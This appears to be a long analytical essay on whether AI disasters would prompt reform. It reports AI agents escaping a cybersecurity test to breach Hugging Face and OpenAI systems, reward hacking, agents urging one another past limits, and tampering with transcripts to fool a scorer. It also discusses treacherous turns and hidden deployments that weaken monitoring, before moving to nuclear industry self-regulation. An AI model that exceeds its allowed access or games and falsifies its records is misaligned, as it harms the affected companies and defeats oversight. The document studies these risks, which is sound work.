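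OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to its own agents. By then they had reached OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 20 July staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the two incidents. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July, ten days after the agents first broke in.

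The known damage was small. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* that Hugging Face publicly said it had found no sign of changes to the models it hosts. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its customers' data. The breach was an accident, but it was closer to a near miss than to a large failure.

### What the investigators could explain

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident. One was reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to earn a high score without doing the task as intended. Some agents had received rewards for cheating this way during training, which made later cheating more likely. Another was persistence. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of those 198 may have been impossible, but the agents rarely gave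 up, and they made up 93% of the tasks that came up on the message board.

The remaining patterns were unauthorised communication and agents taking on each other's goals. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's system because the task didn't call for harming a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. According to Wijk and colleagues, more than 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack joined in quickly, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that it was out of bounds.

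The attack couldn't have raised the agents' scores, because they had already worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, and OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they got it. But a published description of ExploitGym had led them to expect such a check, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn more about the scorer and how to fool it.

Experts disagree about how much of this to blame on the models. In AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, argues that the company had neglected basic engineering practices that would have prevented the breach. She thinks talk of rogue machines lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Stokel-Walker that "rogue" was a fair word for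 behaviour so far from what OpenAI had intended, even if the models had no malicious goals. Both can be right, since the models did something nobody wanted and better isolation would have contained them. But someone who accepts only Khlaaf's account would fix the test environment without changing how the models are trained.

OpenAI's investigation found particular security gaps, impossible tasks and misplaced rewards, all of which it can fix. That is a better result than one might expect from the argument in If Anyone Builds It's online supplement that AI developers never find anything like Apollo 1's worn wire. OpenAI also tried a partial remedy, giving the models the instructions and tools that ChatGPT's customers get. In some cases, this reduced their tendency to break into other systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI is less sure how the training produced the behaviour,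 and says only that the misplaced rewards may have contributed.

Much of this was possible because the models write out their reasoning as they work, and because everything started on OpenAI's own computers. But Wijk and colleagues found that agents had tampered with about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, making it look as if they had run a different command. These were small trials meant to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw changed the logs its graders and monitors rely on, so the two accounts may refer to different records. After a worse failure, investigators might not know which records they could trust.

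The outside investigation was also narrow. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and mostly studied the period from 7 to 13 July. They didn't check OpenAI's own report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from theirs, though they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. According to Obsolete's *The AI race was already out of control*, OpenAI didn't let them investigate the later takeover of its own research servers.

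### Did competitive haste contribute?

None of the four patterns on OpenAI's list is commercial, so the evidence about competition comes mostly from employees who spoke to journalists. The test used for the Boeing case can also apply to this evidence.

Some of OpenAI's decisions clearly made the breach more likely. If it had stopped the test on 27 June, or waited after 5 July until somebody understood the message board, the attack would probably not have happened. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym, required stronger isolation for research agents and at first cut off all their outside network access. It could have taken these precautions in June, though they would have delayed its research.

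There is good evidence that OpenAI was under schedule pressure when it made these decisions, but less evidence that it was worried about a rival. The New York Times reported in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) that two employees had emailed executives months before the breach to say that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) quotes another passage from the article, in which the employees say that no new security measures followed.

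The *Financial Times* did report a link to competition with a rival, in a passage quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI hacking incident exposes mounting risks in AI arms race*. More than half a dozen people said that OpenAI had used increasingly aggressive training methods in its race with Anthropic for the best cybersecurity abilities. Some said the company had been warned that this could end in a breakaway hacking incident. They were in a position to know, but they spoke after the breach, and the passage doesn't mention any document from before it.

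Anthropic and Meta said in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports, but this doesn't settle whether competition was to blame. The race may have made all three companies careless, or perhaps nobody had yet learned to contain models this capable. OpenAI may also have been careless before the race began. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) describes staff raising security concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022. OpenAI never planned to release the model that led the attack, so pressure to meet a launch date can't fully explain why the company kept testing it.

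Haste probably contributed to the breach. Competition with Anthropic is a plausible reason for the haste, but the evidence is weaker than for the 737 MAX, where investigators had Boeing's internal documents. The most useful further evidence would be messages about why staff let the test continue on 27 June and restarted it on 7 July. Some may become public, since Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI.

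### Would a survivable failure come first?

The second claim assumes that a survivable failure will happen before an unsurvivable one. Suppose that survivable failures happen at an average rate of $a$ per year and unsurvivable ones at a rate of $b$, that both rates are constant, and that the two kinds are independent. The chance that neither has happened by time $t$ is $e^{-(a+b)t}$, so the chance that a survivable failure comes first is

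$$\int_0^\infty a\,e^{-(a+b)t}\,dt = \frac{a}{a+b}.$$

As an invented example, suppose $a$ is 0.2, or one survivable failure every five years on average, and $b$ is 0.02, or one unsurvivable failure every fifty years. The chance that a survivable failure comes first is then 0.2/0.22, or 91%, though it might come late. Over the first ten years, there is an 81% chance that a survivable failure comes first, an 8% chance that an unsurvivable one does, and an 11% chance that neither happens.

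There are good reasons to think that $a$ is larger than $b$. Small failures are more common than huge ones in most technologies, and the breach of July 2026 was a small one. Sienicki and Sienicki also stress that a lot has to go wrong before a disaster becomes permanent. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. But nobody has measured $b$, and the lack of an unsurvivable failure so far doesn't show that it is low, because nobody would be left to record one that caused extinction.

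The rates may also change as AI becomes more capable. If both rose in the same proportion, the answer would stay at 91%. But $b$ could easily rise faster, because a weak agent can crash a server but can't resist people who want to switch it off. Suppose $a$ stays at 0.2 while $b$ starts at 0.02 and doubles every year. The chance that a survivable failure comes first is then

$$\int_0^\infty a\,\exp\!\left(-at-\int_0^t b(s)\,ds\right)dt \approx 57\%.$$

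In this example, $b$ overtakes $a$ after a little more than three years. From then on, the next failure is more likely to be unsurvivable than survivable, so anyone counting on a warning would need it to come soon.

Safety work can also lower the chance that a survivable failure comes first, if it removes only the most common faults. If it cut $a$ from 0.2 to 0.02 while $b$ stayed constant at 0.02, that chance would fall to 50%. The work would still be worth doing, since it would prevent harm without making an unsurvivable failure more likely. But people would get fewer warnings, and they might take the lack of failures as proof of safety.

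A survivable failure that comes first reduces the risk of an unsurvivable one only if it leads to some improvement. With $b$ constant at 0.02, the chance of an unsurvivable failure within ten years is 18%, whether or not survivable ones come first. If the first survivable failure led to reforms that permanently halved $b$, that chance would fall to about 13%. The drop is less than half because the world would run the full risk until the first survivable failure, which would take five years on average.

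### Systems that behave well until it is too late

The calculation treats failures as random, but a capable AI system's failures might not be. A system with goals that its makers didn't want would have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called the moment when such a system stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". If he is right, the most dangerous systems would produce few survivable failures, and we could infer little about $b$ from $a$.

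The Hugging Face agents didn't behave like this. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, told Fortune (2026) that he saw no sign of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. He said this in July, before investigators discovered that agents had tampered with their transcripts. But the agents were trying to deceive a scoring program, not people, and they wrote openly about it in their reasoning. This somewhat supports the view that clumsy deception will appear before skilled deception. A developer also runs thousands of copies of a model, and one copy that acts too early could expose a problem the rest had hidden.

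Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, is more pessimistic. Writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she notes that the agents' methods for fooling the scorer would also alter records that people read. She thinks agents like these could easily have been much harder to catch if they had set out to avoid human investigators. She expects that by early 2027 frontier agents will probably be able to keep a group of copies running inside an AI company without its knowledge. That group could recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gain control of the company as staff handed over more of their work. She therefore isn't sure that people will get another warning this clear before it is too late.

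The beginning of this scenario has some independent support. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents inside leading AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal version of such a hidden deployment. Keeping one going and using it to take over a company would be much harder. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that evidence for one step towards catastrophe doesn't automatically support the rest, and that applies here.

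Developers could also remove the warnings by accident. If they train a model until it no longer misbehaves in tests, it may have become safe, or it may have learned to misbehave only where nobody checks. Keeping some detection methods out of training would help developers tell which had happened.

### Harm without a single event

AI could also do permanent harm without any identifiable accident. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation. If AI systems did most of the work, that dependence would weaken, and people could lose their influence over the economy and the state even if every system did what its operator asked.

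Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar path, in which people hand important decisions to AI systems, gradually lose the ability to make those decisions themselves, and finally lose any realistic way to take them back. This could happen while most people are alive and well off. People can delegate decisions and still keep the power to overrule or replace the systems they rely on. The harm becomes permanent only when they lose that power, and there may be no particular day on which that happens.

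The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh separates "decisive" AI risks, such as a sudden takeover, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms weaken institutions until they collapse under a shock they could once have absorbed, much as in the polycrisis Bales describes. Investigators would have an event to study, such as a blackout or a disputed election, but they might fix whatever set off the collapse and miss the years of damage that made it possible.

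The formula $a/(a+b)$ counts only events, so it leaves out gradual harm. If most of the long-term danger is gradual, a 91% chance that a survivable accident comes first is much less reassuring. The accident might lead to better rules against accidents while people kept handing over decisions to AI.

People can learn from slow harm, but they usually take longer. Studies published in 1950 linked smoking to lung cancer, yet cigarette consumption per person in the United States didn't peak until 1963. Governments could also track a gradual loss of human control over AI, for example by counting how often officials overrule an AI system's decisions and checking whether they could still do the work without it. But smokers could still quit once they accepted the evidence, while people who noticed late that they had lost control over AI systems might be unable to regain it.

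## How a disaster changes laws and company practice

Understanding an accident improves safety only if somebody then changes a law, a product or a habit. Governments can force a whole industry to change. Companies may also change on their own because they lost money in an accident or learned something from it.

### From public attention to a law

The best-known account of how governments take up a problem is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the American political scientist John Kingdon. He described three "streams" that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they should fix. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from interest groups. When the streams meet, they open what Kingdon called a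 policy window, a short period in which a large change is possible. Somebody usually has to bring the streams together by keeping a proposal ready and presenting it as the answer to the problem that has just alarmed officials.

A disaster mainly affects which problems policymakers pay attention to, and it can't supply a proposal for solving them. Congress passed an oil pollution law within a year and a half of the Exxon Valdez spill in 1989, but it had been arguing about similar bills for more than a decade.

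Thomas Birkland, another American political scientist, studied which disasters have this effect. He defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly rare. It does harm, or suggests that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or group. The public and officials learn of it at about the same time, so an industry can't keep the problem quiet while it prepares its defence. In *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland argues that turning attention into policy also requires media coverage, an issue that matters to much of the public, groups that campaign on it, and existing ideas.

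The economist Anthony Downs explained in 1972 why policy windows close. He thought that public attention to many problems goes through five stages:

1. Experts worry about the problem, but the public doesn't.
2. An event alarms the public, and people feel confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up.
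4. They become discouraged, frightened or bored, and attention falls.
5. Another problem takes its place, although agencies and programmes created during the second stage often carry on.

The last stage matters most for the second claim, because a disaster would make the industry safer only if a resulting rule outlasted the public's attention. On Downs's account, an agency with its own staff and budget is more likely to survive than a promise to investigate, but its supporters have to create it before most people start to consider what they would have to give up.

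### How often governments learn from disasters

Official investigations follow most disasters, but Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), says they lead to real learning "not very often". He gives no count, but he describes five common patterns:

| Investigation | Change in policy | Birkland's example |
|---|---|---|
| Little or none | Sudden | The USA Patriot Act, passed just after the attacks of 11 September 2001 |
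| Incomplete, or meant to protect officials | Little basis for any | The White House report on Hurricane Katrina |
| Carried through | Unrelated to the findings | The Department of Homeland Security, launched two days before the commission on the attacks |
| Careful | None | Some aviation safety investigations |
| Careful | Based on the findings | Closer inspection of heat shields after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia |

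Birkland regards only the last pattern as learning. In most of the others, people used the disaster to promote something they already wanted. One drawback of Kingdon's ready-made proposals is that they may have little to do with what went wrong. Moving the US disaster agency into the new department, for example, left the country less prepared for natural disasters, according to Birkland's *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*.

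Birkland also compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents in *After Disaster* (1997), and the 2006 book compares earthquakes and hurricanes with terrorism and attacks on aviation. One difference is that people discuss the danger of earthquakes more between disasters than they do the danger of hurricanes. In *New York Times* stories from 1990 to 2002, Birkland found that all but 13 of 376 about hurricanes concerned a particular storm, while 210 of 345 about earthquakes appeared when there was no earthquake in the news. Many of those 210 discussed larger earthquakes that might come.

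Attention after a disaster also tends to produce money for recovery rather than prevention. From 1988 to mid-1996, the main US programme of grants for preventing disaster damage received less than 2% of what the government spent on general disaster relief. Birkland cites a study that estimated four dollars of benefit for every dollar spent on such prevention. Rebuilding is the best time to make a town safer, but people want their homes back, and politicians gain more from handing out relief quickly.

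### What an accident costs the company

Companies can also change without a new law, because accidents are expensive. Liability, the duty to pay for harm, gives a company a reason to be careful before anything goes wrong. An accident strengthens that reason, because executives see that the danger is real and rivals learn from the court cases how much they might have to pay. But the incentive is limited because a company can't lose more than it owns. Lawsuits can also discourage engineers from writing down what went wrong, because the victims' lawyers may read it.

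Insurers have their own reason to prevent accidents. After a bad one, they can charge more, demand precautions or refuse cover. In the nineteenth century, American boiler insurers employed inspectors who looked for faults before the boilers exploded. This works only if premiums reflect the risk. Birkland points out that the US government kept flood insurance artificially cheap, which encouraged people to build where floods were likely. An insurer also can't easily set a price for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, so it may exclude that risk from the policy. The insured company then has to stop the activity or carry on without cover.

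Customers can punish a company faster than a court can, but only if they blame that company and can switch to another. The economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied US airline accidents from 1960 to 1985 and found that passengers reacted only weakly to an airline's crash. Business customers who have built their products around one supplier may find it even harder to switch.

A falling share price mostly reflects these other costs, because investors are estimating the fines, lawsuits, lost sales and stricter rules to come. It still puts pressure on executives, who usually own shares and can lose their jobs. The falls tend to be small. Borenstein and Zimmerman found an average loss of about 1% of an airline's market value, much less than the harm the accidents did to society. Gunther Capelle-Blancard and Marie-Aude Laguna (2010) studied 64 explosions at chemical plants and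 refineries and found an average fall of 1.3% over two days. An ordinary accident is therefore unlikely to frighten a large company's executives into changing how it works, although an exceptional one could.

### When rivals have a reason to police one another

One company's accident can also hurt its competitors. Michael Barnett and Andrew King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008) that an accident at one US chemical company lowered the share prices of others. The effect was stronger after the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. It weakened after the industry's trade association adopted a shared code of conduct, Responsible Care, in 1988.

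Shared damage doesn't always make rivals want to police one another, because they may also gain from an accident. Suppose a competitor's accident costs a company $d$ in lost public trust and stricter rules, but brings it $g$ in customers and staff who leave the competitor. If joint inspections reduce the yearly chance of such an accident by $q$ and cost the company $c$ a year, they are worth paying for when

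$$q(d - g) > c.$$

If $d$ is $10 billion, $g$ is $4 billion and $q$ is two percentage points, the company should be willing to pay up to $120 million a year. If $g$ rises to $10 billion, the company has no financial reason to pay anything.

The damage $d$ is largest when outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, or when a regulator might shut all of them down. American nuclear operators were in that position in 1979, and they also had little to gain from one another's troubles, because most sold electricity in a protected local market. They set up a joint inspection body within a year of the Three Mile Island accident. In a race, the gain $g$ from a rival's setback could be very large, since it may decide who finishes first. AI developers would then have much less reason to keep one another safe, unless they expected an accident to stop everyone.

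Even when policing is worthwhile for the group, each company would prefer to leave it to the others. Such free-riding is easier to prevent when there are few companies and the group can punish or expel a careless one. Responsible Care at first had no real penalties. King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. But a 2013 study by Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran estimated that taking part cut accidents by more than half. So the code may have worked better against accidents, which harm the whole industry's reputation, than against routine pollution.

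Barnett and King's result also suggests that such a scheme could weaken itself, because once investors stop blaming the whole industry for one firm's accident, the other firms have less reason to care whether that firm is safe.

### What organisations learn from failure

The company routes described so far give a company a reason to be safer, but it also has to work out how. Peter Madsen, who also studied airlines' profits and accidents, and Vinit Desai (2010) tested whether organisations that launch rockets learn more from failure or from success. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they analysed more than 4,600 launches, including 426 failures, in nine countries from 1957 to 2004. Organisations that had already failed were less likely to fail again. After a year, they kept 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a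 success. If those rates held, after three years they would still have about 70% of the knowledge from a failure and 4% from a success.

Desai argues that failure makes managers look for solutions. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), he compares two space shuttle flights. A piece of insulation broke off Atlantis in 2002 and damaged a booster, but the shuttle returned safely and NASA did little about it. When insulation broke off Columbia soon afterwards, the shuttle was destroyed and seven people died. Investigators then recommended 29 changes.

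The rocket figures may exaggerate how much organisations learn, because the statistical method behind them can find learning where there is none. Bennett and Snyder's *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (2017) lists Madsen and Desai's study among those that estimate the chance of failure from an organisation's running totals of past successes and failures. Bennett and Snyder simulated an organisation that fails at random 1% of the time and never learns. Each run of successes ends in a failure, so failures always come when the run's total of successes is highest. This makes successes appear to raise the chance of failure. To fit the whole record, the method must then estimate that past failures lower that chance, which looks like learning. The method correctly found no effect in less than 1% of 1,000 sets of random data.

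Bennett and Snyder, who also worked on the New York emissions study, suggest counting only failures in the last few attempts. They applied this method to more than 111,000 American liver transplants and found no direct evidence of learning. When a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was, if anything, more likely to die too. They didn't reanalyse the rocket launches, and they note that some of the earlier studies may avoid the flaw because their methods differ. Still, the flaw is serious enough to make the 89% figure weak evidence. The journal that published Bennett and Snyder gave them an award, and its announcement, *Strategy Science Best Paper Award 2026*, argues that close studies of a few organisations are more informative on this subject than large samples that use the flawed method.

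*Learning From Software Failures* (2025) is based on interviews with ten software engineers at a national space research centre and five at other organisations where failures can have very serious consequences. It found that learning from failures was informal and unplanned, even though these organisations have strong reasons to do it well. *Lessons We Don't Learn* concludes that emergency services can identify lessons fairly easily but repeat the same mistakes in one incident after another.

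Organisations probably learn more from a disaster when its cause is clear. In *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments*, Schulze, Barlow and Angus accept that organisations can learn from failures that are rare and easy to explain, but say it is unclear when they learn from frequent failures with uncertain causes. Security gaps like those behind the Hugging Face breach are easier to explain, and so to learn from, than unwanted habits that a model acquires in training.

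### Why near misses can make people bolder

People often draw the wrong conclusion from near misses. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and people working for NASA to rate the manager of an imaginary space mission, whose decisions led to success, failure, or a near miss in which only luck saved the mission. People rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one who failed.

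In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley asked people to choose between a safer and a riskier course for a mission. They gave two groups the same data about failures, but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and took the risk more often, although the mission was no less dangerous. Heinrich, Seifert and Then cite a similar reaction in field data from 1978, where people who had escaped flood damage by luck let their insurance lapse.

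Someone who knows nothing about a danger can reasonably feel a little safer after surviving it. But suppose engineers know that insulation hits a vital part of a spacecraft in one out of ten strikes. They should already expect most strikes to be harmless, so one harmless strike gives them almost no evidence about the next. It is still evidence that insulation is coming loose, and if they had thought this very unlikely, they should become more worried.

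People's conclusions also depend on how they describe the event to themselves. In later experiments by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, people took more risks when they saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen, and fewer when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*. Most people seem to see near misses the first way by default. An article from AIHA, an association of workplace health and safety specialists, says safety professionals are nearly alone in routinely treating near misses as warnings. An AI developer could therefore become less careful after an incident that did little damage, particularly if it described the incident as proof that its safeguards had worked.

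### When governments act together

A national law can bind every competitor in one country, but a common rule for frontier AI would also have to cover foreign developers. Five conditions seem to make an international agreement more likely after a crisis:

1. **A suitable institution already exists.** After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, governments agreed two treaties within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft them, and the Soviet Union was a member.
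2. **The cause is clear.** Fallout from Chernobyl pointed to one reactor, whereas governments still disagree about how Covid-19 began.
3. **The harm crosses borders.** Three Mile Island worried other countries but led to no treaty, because American regulators could fix the gaps it revealed.
4. **Governments want to cooperate.** They are less willing if they expect a rival to gain more from the agreement, or if voters want them to look after their own country first, as many did when vaccines were scarce in 2021.
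5. **A solution is available.** When governments agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer in 1987, a leading manufacturer had already developed substitutes.

These conditions come from a handful of cases, so they are closer to a checklist than a tested theory. They also overlap. A clear cause makes it harder for a government to blame someone else, which makes cooperation easier, and a cheap solution means the government has less to lose by cooperating. A treaty also may not deal with the underlying danger. The two agreements after Chernobyl covered warning other countries and sending help, but didn't set binding standards for building or running reactors.

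### The disasters people remember

Arguments that disasters lead to reform usually rest on famous examples, and some disasters are famous because reform followed. Suppose that 20 out of 100 disasters lead to reform. If people remember 80% of those 20 but only 10% of the other 80, they remember 16 disasters with reform and 8 without. Two thirds of the disasters they remember led to reform, compared with one fifth of all 100.

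At least ten of the twelve warning signs listed by AI Impacts led to a noticeable change in policy or public opinion. But AI Impacts was looking for events that had shaped an industry's rules, so a high proportion was almost certain. Two of the ten, mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, also contributed to European opposition to genetically modified food, though neither involved it.

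A fairer test starts with the disasters and then looks at what followed. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues did this for floods, storms and other natural hazards in 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (2021). They measured how many disasters each country had from 2007 to 2011 and how severe these were compared with its own past, then checked whether its policies for reducing disaster risk had improved by 2011–2015. About 74% of the countries reported an improvement, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters didn't improve more than the rest and, if anything, improved slightly less.

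Most countries with bad disasters made progress, so anyone who looked only at those countries might have credited the disasters. Chile and Japan both had unusually severe disasters, but Chile reported a large improvement and Japan reported almost none.

The governments graded their own progress in this study, which makes the results less reliable. Natural hazards also differ from industrial accidents because there is usually no company to sue and no product to ban. The study therefore doesn't show that an AI disaster would change nothing, though it does make it hard to assume that disasters normally lead to reform.

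Accident rates can mislead in a similar way. If an industry averages one serious accident a year and has three in one year by chance, there is about a 92% chance that it will have fewer the next year, even if nobody changes anything. Good evidence that a disaster made an industry safer would be an improvement that lasts for many years, goes beyond the earlier trend, and comes from changes that address the cause.

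## Disasters after which an industry became safer

American nuclear power after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 comes close to meeting that standard. Emergency reactor shutdowns became less frequent for decades, and the improvement sped up at an age when most plants have stopped improving much. The operators responded mainly by starting to inspect one another.

### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

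The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted part of a reactor core and led to billions of dollars in losses, cleanup costs and lawsuits, but did little or no measurable harm to anyone's health. Before it, American utilities mostly ran their nuclear plants in isolation, which helps explain why the warning from the Davis-Besse plant never reached the staff at Three Mile Island. The country had only 12 full-scale control room simulators where operators could practise for emergencies.

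A presidential commission investigated the Three Mile Island accident and called for stricter federal rules. It also said the industry should set and police its own standards. Two months later, in December 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). By the end of 1980, every utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined.

The standard history of INPO is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Its title echoes a speech by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told other chief executives that each of them was "a hostage of every other licensee". *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) explains that one more accident could have led the government to close every reactor, because electricity can come from other fuels. Since 1975, US law had also required all reactor owners to share the bill if an accident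 at any one plant did enough damage. *Why is INPO far more effective* (Devanney) argues that the utilities took this seriously only after Three Mile Island.

### Inspections, grades and insurance

After the 2010 spill, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for drilling companies. INPO then inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years. Each team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and a week or two writing and reviewing its report. It also watched operators handle simulated emergencies. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to aim only at satisfying them.

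INPO then gave each plant a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. About 40% of the plants got a 1, and 10 to 15% got a 3 or a 4. A 5 led to a shutdown, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. One chief executive called the system "management by embarrassment". Once a year, INPO's president gathered the utilities' chief executives in a private room and showed them everyone's grades. A chief executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it to the others on the spot.

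INPO originally sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and found the wording so tactful that he concluded INPO was afraid of upsetting the chief executives. INPO later sent each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive said this led to franker discussions. The disadvantage is that the public can't see the grades, although INPO tells the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), about serious problems at particular plants.

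Low grades also cost utilities money. The utilities jointly own a company that insures their plants against damage. It can look at INPO's grades and charges less for plants with better ones. A utility that left INPO would have to arrange equivalent oversight and would risk losing its insurance. No utility had ever left INPO when the oil spill commission reported.

These pressures didn't always work quickly. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on duty. INPO sent more inspectors and stern letters, and its president met privately with executives of the plant's owner, Philadelphia Electric, but little changed. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Philadelphia Electric submitted a plan for restarting it, but a panel that INPO had set up condemned the plan, and several top executives lost their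 jobs. INPO's criticism probably had more effect then because the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen the plant.

### What happened to unplanned shutdowns

Most unplanned shutdowns begin with a scram, in which control rods rapidly enter the core and stop the nuclear reaction. A scram is the safe response to a fault, but frequent scrams are a bad sign because most follow a breakdown or a mistake. They also strain the equipment and rely on safety systems that could fail too. The median American plant had 7.3 unplanned automatic scrams in 1980 and none in 2000, according to *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), a report by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group.

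Raw counts can mislead, because a reactor that is already off can't scram, and many plants spent more time shut down after the accident. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, therefore estimated the hazard of an unplanned outage while a reactor was running. They used 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants between 1976 and 1991, and the following model:

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\,a_{kj} + x\beta}$$

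Here $t$ is the time since the reactor last started, and $h_0(t)$ is the pattern common to all plants, which tend to fail more often just after starting up. The term $x\beta$ adjusts for factors such as the time since the last refuelling and the length of the previous outage. After these adjustments, $a_{kj}$ measures how risky plant $k$ was in period $j$. Compared with 1976–79, the average hazard was 20% lower in 1980–85 and 49% lower in 1986–91. The hazard fell significantly at 27 of the 47 plants and rose significantly at none.

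Plants usually improve as their staff gain experience, but the gains tend to shrink after the first ten years. Most of the improvement here came after 1985, when the plants were entering their second decade or well into it. This timing fits the reforms, many of which took years. For example, the industry had 71 full-scale simulators by 1988.

The improvement was also greatest at the worst plants. Of the 15 plants with the highest hazard before the accident, 12 improved significantly, compared with 3 of the 15 with the lowest. Some of the worst plants may have just had bad luck in the 1970s, but a return to normal in their luck wouldn't halve the average for the whole group.

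Taylor and Wolak list several other reasons why American reactors became more reliable, including mergers, bonuses from state regulators for plants that produced more, and the sale of electricity at market prices. Most of these changes came too late to explain much of the fall before 1992, though they may explain some of the later improvement. The number of companies operating reactors dropped from 45 to 25 after 1995, and the plant sales that Hausman studied took place around 2000.

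INPO's effect is much harder to separate from the NRC's. Every utility joined INPO, so there is no group of plants that shows what the NRC would have achieved alone. After the accident the NRC inspected plants more often, demanded more detailed reports and required better control rooms and training. In the late 1980s it kept several plants shut for years. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* also credits the agency's policy of basing at least two inspectors at every site. Critics have said that the NRC relied too much on the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself.

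### Did fewer shutdowns mean safer reactors?

Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the plant's undamaged reactor had the lowest outage hazard of the 47 reactors. As David and colleagues point out, it had the same valve flaw as its neighbour, so a reactor could run smoothly for years with a dangerous fault. Counting shutdowns can also tempt operators to avoid a shutdown they need. An NRC staff paper describes a 1989 letter in which INPO's president warned that too much emphasis on the numbers could lead to unsafe practices.

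But other measures improved too. According to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*, the number of "significant events", such as failures of safety equipment, fell from almost 2.5 per plant in 1985 to 0.1 in 2007.

The United States has had no comparable nuclear accident since 1979, but this is only modest evidence that reactors became safer. By 1979 American reactors had run for roughly a tenth of their total operating time to date. Even if the risk had never changed, the only accident of this severity would have had about a one in ten chance of happening in that first tenth. The case that reactors became safer therefore depends mainly on the record of smaller failures.

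The reforms have lasted. INPO still grades plants from 1 to 5, according to the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report*, though since 2021 it has tailored its teams more closely to each plant's performance. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* reports that 90 of the country's 95 reactors were in the NRC's top category for safety and security in 2025. Oversight may now be loosening. In 2026 NRC staff proposed changes to inspections, partly because the president had ordered the agency to "reduce unnecessary burdens".

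The reforms also saved about $48 million a year in replacement electricity, because the 27 plants that improved significantly lost 125 fewer days of operation a year to unplanned outages. But the accident also helped to stop the industry from growing for about three decades, which harmed people's health wherever utilities burned coal instead.

### Chernobyl

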